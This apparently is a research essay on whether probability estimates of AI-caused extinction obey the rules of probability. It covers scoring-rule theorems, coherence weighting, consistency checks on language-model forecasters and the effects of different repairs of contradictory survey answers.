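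Unequal noise could produce the remaining contradictions. If researchers' underlying estimate was 7% for both "extremely bad" outcomes and catastrophe, Costello and Watts's formula reproduces the survey's averages of about 9% and 16.5% with a noise rate, d, of 2% for the first question and 11% for the second. The catastrophe question asks about a more complicated event, so its answers may be noisier. But they would need to be more than five times as noisy by this measure, and nobody has checked whether they are.

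The other explanations all fit the loss-of-control result. Mentioning a loss of control supplies a cause, brings particular futures to mind, and names something that many people in the field worry about. One test would be to ask a new group about catastrophe from AI "whether or not humans lose control of it". This is the same event as catastrophe from AI in general, so a higher answer would have to come from the wording. Tversky and Kahneman ran this test with Linda and found that merely mentioning feminism raised the rating. On a nine-point scale, separate groups gave average ratings of 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 4.5 for "feminist bank teller". A similar result for AI would point to the causal story or to the futures that come to mind, though mentioning a loss of control might also remind people of their concern.

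The superforecasters' repeated answers in the study of warning events by McCaslin and colleagues sometimes agreed poorly, but nobody seems to have tested whether averaging a person's repeated answers about AI risk makes their estimates more coherent. A test would need to leave enough time between answers for people to forget what they said, without enough AI news in between to change their minds.

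Expertise in AI may not help much unless people can see that the questions overlap. The doctors Tversky and Kahneman tested knew medicine well and still broke the rule. So did 85% of doctoral students with advanced training in probability and decision theory, in a version of the Linda problem where the two key statements were mixed into a list of eight. Statistical training made a clear difference only when people rated the two statements side by side. AI researchers generally know enough mathematics to see that 10% can't be part of 5%, but they will notice the contradiction only if they think to compare the two answers.

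## Are coherent answers more accurate, and can incoherent ones be repaired?

If a person's probabilities contradict each other, some coherent set of numbers would score better for accuracy no matter what happens. Experiments on questions with known answers suggest that coherent people are often more accurate than incoherent ones, though this doesn't follow from the first point. Nobody can check whether it holds for forecasts of extinction, and the method used to repair contradictory answers can change a group's median estimate more than tenfold.

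### A better score in every possible future

A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. The best-known rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. De Finetti, who had also developed the betting argument for coherence, found that anyone with incoherent probabilities could switch to a coherent set that would give a better total score whatever happened.

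The hypothetical respondent who gives 6% to extinction from AI by 2100 and 4% to extinction from any cause could switch to 5% for both:

| By 2100 | Error of 6% and 4% | Error of 5% and 5% | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 0.06² + 0.04² = 0.0052 | 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.0050 | 0.0002 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.94² + 0.96² = 1.8052 | 0.95² + 0.95² = 1.8050 | 0.0002 |
| Something else causes extinction | 0.06² + 0.96² = 0.9252 | 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.9050 | 0.0202 |

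In the first two rows the improvement is only 0.0002, which is half the square of the gap between the two answers, or (0.06 − 0.04)² ÷ 2. A person who said 60% and 40% would gain at least 0.02, a hundred times as much, while one who said 0.6% and 0.4% might gain only 0.000002.

The general level of the answers matters far more than their coherence. If humanity survives, lowering both answers from 5% to 1% improves the score by 0.0048, which is 24 times the gain from removing the contradiction. In that case, incoherent answers of 3% for AI and 2% for any cause would also score better than coherent answers of 5% for both, with an error of 0.0013.

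The theorem doesn't show which of the two numbers was wrong. Suppose the respondent meant to type 3% for AI. Their real views are then 3% and 4%, but those numbers would score 1.8625 if AI caused extinction, worse than the contradictory pair's 1.8052. Only answers within about a percentage point of 5% and 5% score better than the contradictory pair in all three cases, and the respondent may not believe any of them.

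The improvement also applies to the sum of the two errors, so one answer can still get worse. If humanity survives, lowering the AI answer from 6% to 5% makes it more accurate, but raising the answer for all causes from 4% to 5% makes it less accurate. In that case, a researcher who cared only about the total risk would have done better to keep the original 4%.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, 2007) proved the same theorem for every continuous scoring rule that is *proper*, meaning that people expect their best score when they state what they believe. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who believes 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.2425 if they say 65%. They also proved the converse, that no rival set of estimates can beat a coherent one in every outcome.

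Absolute error, which leaves out the squaring, isn't proper. The person who believes 60% expects an error of 0.48 from saying so but only 0.47 from saying 65%. Under this rule, nothing beats the respondent's 6% and 4% in every outcome, and 5% and 5% only ties with them in the first two rows of the table. The theorem is therefore a reason to be coherent only if there is a reason to prefer proper rules. The obvious reason is that a measure of accuracy shouldn't reward exaggeration. Critics reply that it is circular to defend the rules of probability with scoring rules that statisticians chose to suit probabilities. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce tried to avoid this circularity by deriving the theorem from conditions that any reasonable measure of accuracy should meet. Mathematicians have since weakened the assumptions further. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination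 Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), the total score no longer has to be a simple sum of the scores for each question.

### Are coherent people more accurate?

The theorem compares a person's estimates with a corrected version of those estimates. To test whether coherent people know more than incoherent ones, researchers need questions with known answers.

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, tested *coherence weighting*, which gives people more influence on a group's average the less they contradict themselves. They asked 58 psychology students to estimate the probabilities of four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The probabilities for Armstrong and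 Aldrin should add up to the probability for "one of the two". The team adjusted each student's answers to the nearest coherent set, then gave less weight to students whose answers needed more adjustment. The weighted averages were up to 30% more accurate than simple averages of the original answers.

Other researchers have found gains on real forecasts. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) got better forecasts of sports and the economy from a method that also let people skip questions. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang and colleagues (2011) applied weighting to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting made the group's forecasts significantly more accurate than repairing the answers without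 it.

The best account of why weighting works comes from *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, in which Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the students' answers. About half of the students had seen the four statements on a topic one after another. The others had gone through all 60 topics before returning to the first. Weighting helped much more in the second group, where it cut the average error by up to 21%, even though those students could hardly have remembered their answers from 60 questions earlier.

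Collins and colleagues explain that a student who knows who was first on the moon can be coherent without remembering their earlier answers. Whenever they are asked, they will say 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for one of the two, and these answers are coherent because they are true. A student who is guessing will probably contradict themselves unless the statements are next to each other, where anyone who can add will be coherent. Coherence about the moon landing was therefore a sign of knowing about that topic rather than of good judgment in general. Students' coherence on the other 59 topics was a poor predictor of their accuracy on the remaining one.

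In a second set of experiments, 2,858 people estimated how common certain genes were in two species of turtle on an invented island. They could work out the exact answers from the statistics they were given, so following the rules of probability was most of the task. Giving more weight to coherent answers cut the average error by up to 38%. But four people answered 50% to every question, which was coherent. In large groups, the strictest weighting sometimes gave these four so much influence that the results got worse.

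In another experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated how likely it was that a captive in a fictional case belonged to each of four tribes. Their four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to over 150%. Moving each analyst's answers to the nearest set that added up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, but then giving the more coherent analysts extra weight made the group's answers slightly less accurate.

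### Why extinction is different

Some students know who first walked on the moon, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether humanity will survive the century. A student who is wrongly certain that it was Aldrin can give answers as coherent as those of a student who knows it was Armstrong. Similarly, a person who is certain that AI will kill everyone can coherently give 100% for extinction from AI and 100% for extinction from any cause, whether or not they are right.

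At the other extreme, someone who answers zero to every question about extinction is perfectly coherent too. Their risk from AI is no higher than their total risk, their risk by 2050 is no higher than by 2100, and any chain of zeros multiplies to zero. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, five people gave extinction from all causes a probability of exactly zero. Coherence weighting would give full weight to any of them who also answered zero for AI. Their forecasts for 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case they will get perfect accuracy scores as well.

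The usual weighting formulas also favour low estimates. They measure how far a person's answers are from the nearest coherent set, in absolute terms. One formula then sets the weight at e^(−10 × distance), where 10 is a strictness setting that the researcher chooses:

| Extinction from AI | Extinction from any cause | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0014 | 99% |
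| 6% | 4% | 0.014 | 87% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.14 | 24% |

The last three people each put the risk from AI at one and a half times the total risk, so their errors are proportionally the same, but the most worried person loses most of their influence. People who attribute most of the risk to AI are also the most likely to contradict themselves by chance. Weighting a survey on AI risk by coherence could therefore lower the group's estimate even if the worried people knew as much as everyone else.

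Coherence can still serve as one check among several. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written shortly before the tournament, proposes testing methods for judging unscorable forecasts against both logical coherence and accuracy on questions that resolve soon. It also recommends training people to estimate probabilities below 1%, which most forecasters have little practice doing.

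### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Researchers can test the link between coherence and accuracy more easily on language models than on people. A model can answer thousands of related questions, each in a fresh conversation, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. Models also make mistakes similar to people's. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that estimates from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, broke the rules of probability in the same pattern as people's estimates.

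Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on forecasters built from the models of the time. They measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could lock in by betting against the model's answers, and compared the results with the squared error of its forecasts. These are three of the checks, with results first for questions from prediction markets and then for questions made from news articles:

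| Rule | Share of checks that OpenAI's o1-mini failed | Correlation between contradictions and error across forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Subset rule | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Chain rule, with two steps | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Law of total probability | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

A model failed if its contradiction was about as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Obeying the chain rule correlated closely with accuracy, but obeying the law of total probability hardly did by this measure. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may just be both more coherent and more accurate.

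They then tried to make a model consistent by generating related questions and adjusting its forecast to fit the answers. The model became more consistent on the rules they had enforced, but it didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a better total score for a set of related answers, but not a better score for the one answer the forecaster wanted. A model could also pass several of the checks by answering 50% every time.

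Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more dependably than training for consistency improves accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a small model to forecast events. By the betting measure, its violations of the subset rule fell by 67%, but it got worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

Newer models make fewer simple mistakes. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models rated two events together as likelier than one of them alone in at most 10% of English test items, and three never did. But all five got the order wrong about 30% of the time on questions where the probability should steadily rise or fall as some quantity increases.

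In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, using puzzles with exact answers. In one puzzle, Potash gave the models a news source's track record and asked for the probability that its latest claim was true. In separate conversations, the models estimated how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was to be true if the source was careful and if it was careless. The direct answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figures implied by their other answers by less than two percentage points on average.

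For all seven models, the direct answer tended to be further from the truth when it conflicted with the model's other answers. Part of this is automatic, because two different figures for the same probability can't both be right. Potash could also see which figure was worse, and it depended on the model. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself, the direct answer was usually worse. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figure calculated from the parts was worse. This is a warning to both sides of the argument over Carlsmith's six premises, because neither the overall estimate nor the product of the steps was always more accurate.

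Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random noise from lasting contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and another model, GLM 5.3, had equally large contradictions on average. Most of GLM's were noise that would shrink with repeated asking and averaging, while many of Gemini's stayed the same under every wording.

### Repairing a model's forecasts

The most thorough comparison of repairs is by Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which could also search the news. For each question they generated related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or at least 5%, and tried several ways of reconciling the answers:

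| Method | Change in squared error | Change in violations of the subset rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move the answers to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Use a language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Train a model to reconcile the answers after reading the reasons for each | −9.3% | −83% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. The trained model left some contradictions in place but improved accuracy the most. Nearly all of its advantage over the simple mathematical repair came from the written reasons; without them, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasons presumably helped the model tell which of the conflicting answers rested on better evidence, which it couldn't do from the numbers alone.

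Averaging ten forecasts shrank the violations by 53%. If the contradictions had been independent random errors, averaging should have shrunk the violations by about 68% or more, because such errors shrink with the square root of the number of answers. Some of the contradictions therefore probably persisted across forecasts.

Another approach is to extract better probabilities from inside the model. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, did this using the strings of numbers that models use to represent events, and required the extracted probabilities to add up properly. These probabilities were more coherent than the models' stated answers and close to the true probabilities.

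### Do models contradict themselves about AI risk?

No published study seems to have compared a model's related answers about AI risk. Kauk came closest in November 2026, when 241 models gave a median probability of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. But each model answered only that one question about risk, so the study can't show whether a model's risk estimates contradict each other.

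In the study, 88% of the models' answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of such a catastrophe. A good test would be to ask the same models for the probability of a catastrophe caused by loss of control, using the wording that produced the higher median among AI researchers, and count how many give this narrower event a higher probability than a catastrophe from any cause.

The test would need several runs per question, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Stable differences between models and settings explained only about 54% of the variation in single answers, but 85% when five runs were averaged. Even then, a contradiction might not reveal much about how models reason. Their training data probably included coverage of the surveys of AI researchers, so they could be repeating the two published medians.

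### What each repair does to a survey

Suppose five people estimate the risk of extinction by 2100, and three of them give AI a higher number than all causes together. Chloe took "any cause" to mean any cause other than AI. Dev answered the AI question on the assumption that governments would leave AI alone, but not the other one. Ella was guessing both times. The table gives each person's answer for AI and then for any cause, under five ways of dealing with the problem:

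| | Original answers | Drop the incoherent | Nearest by difference | Nearest by ratio | Let people revise | Divide up 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Ben | 1%, 2% | 1%, 2% | 1%, 2% | 1%, 2% | 1%, 2% | 1%, 3% |
| Chloe | 9%, 1% | – | 5%, 5% | 3%, 3% | 9%, 10% | 8%, 10% |
| Dev | 20%, 5% | – | 12.5%, 12.5% | 10%, 10% | 4%, 5% | 6%, 8% |
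| Ella | 40%, 30% | – | 35%, 35% | 34.6%, 34.6% | 40%, 45% | 25%, 35% |
| **Median** | **9%, 2%** | **0.5%, 1%** | **5%, 5%** | **3%, 3%** | **4%, 5%** | **6%, 8%** |

Dropping the people who contradicted themselves is the simplest method and does the most damage here. It cuts the median for AI from 9% to 0.5%, because those three people, Chloe, Dev and Ella, were also the most worried about AI. It also discards all their answers, including the clear ones. Ana stays in, although her answer of exactly zero may be the least defensible in the group.

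Moving answers to the nearest coherent set keeps everyone in the survey. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) traces this method to a principle of "minimal mutilation", which is to change people's answers as little as possible. But the smallest change depends on how you measure it. The smallest change by difference replaces Chloe's 9% and 1% with their ordinary average, 5%. The smallest change by ratio divides the 9% by three and multiplies the 1% by three, so both become 3%. Squared error leads to the first repair, and the logarithmic score, another proper rule, leads to something very close to the second, so the accuracy theorem can't settle which is better.

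Both versions give respondents an opinion that few people hold. The nearest coherent set always makes the two answers equal, so all three repaired respondents seem to think that only AI could cause extinction. Chloe actually put other causes at 1%, and Dev's actual figure for AI was 4%, far below 12.5% or 10%. The ratio method also fails if someone gives 10% to AI and zero to all causes, because its only possible repair is zero for both.

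When a group's answers are incoherent, repairing them before averaging can give a different result from averaging first. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two flu experts. Amira gives a pandemic in a certain year a 50% chance and no pandemic a 10% chance, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. Scaling each expert's answers up in proportion until they total 100% makes the chances of a pandemic 83% and 25%, which average 54%. Averaging first gives 35% for each outcome, which scales up to 50%. Repairing by difference, which adds the same number of percentage points to each of an expert's answers, gives 50% in either order.

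Letting people revise is the only repair in the table that recovers what Chloe and Dev meant. It works less well for Ella, who had no settled view and may have raised her total to 45% just to clear the warning. Lowering her AI figure to 25% instead would have made her answers equally coherent. Revision also erases the evidence of how often people contradict themselves, unless the researchers keep the first answers. It can take several reminders, as it did in McCaslin and colleagues' study of warning events.

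The format in the last column prevents contradictions. People divide 100% among extinction from AI, extinction from anything else, and no extinction, and the survey adds the first two to get the total risk of extinction. Because no one can break the subset rule, the survey can't show who would have broken it. The format may also change the answers, so the figures in that column are only one possibility. Listing "anything else" separately reminds people of other dangers, which might raise the total. But having to divide up 100% may lower the figures, as it perhaps did when AI researchers estimated the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes.

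A similar method is to ask people for the total risk and then for AI's share of it. Someone who answers 10% and "about half" has implied a 5% risk from AI, and this figure can't exceed the total as long as the share is no more than 100%. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites research in which probabilities derived from relative judgments of this general kind had advantages over those people gave directly. For extinction, the total would still be a guess, and any error in it would carry over to the figure for AI.

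Once a study is finished, written reasons such as those from the tournament may be the best guide to repairing incoherent answers, as they were for GPT-5.1. If someone like Dev had explained that their 20% assumed no regulation, an analyst could leave that figure out of the comparison instead of averaging it with an answer to a different question.
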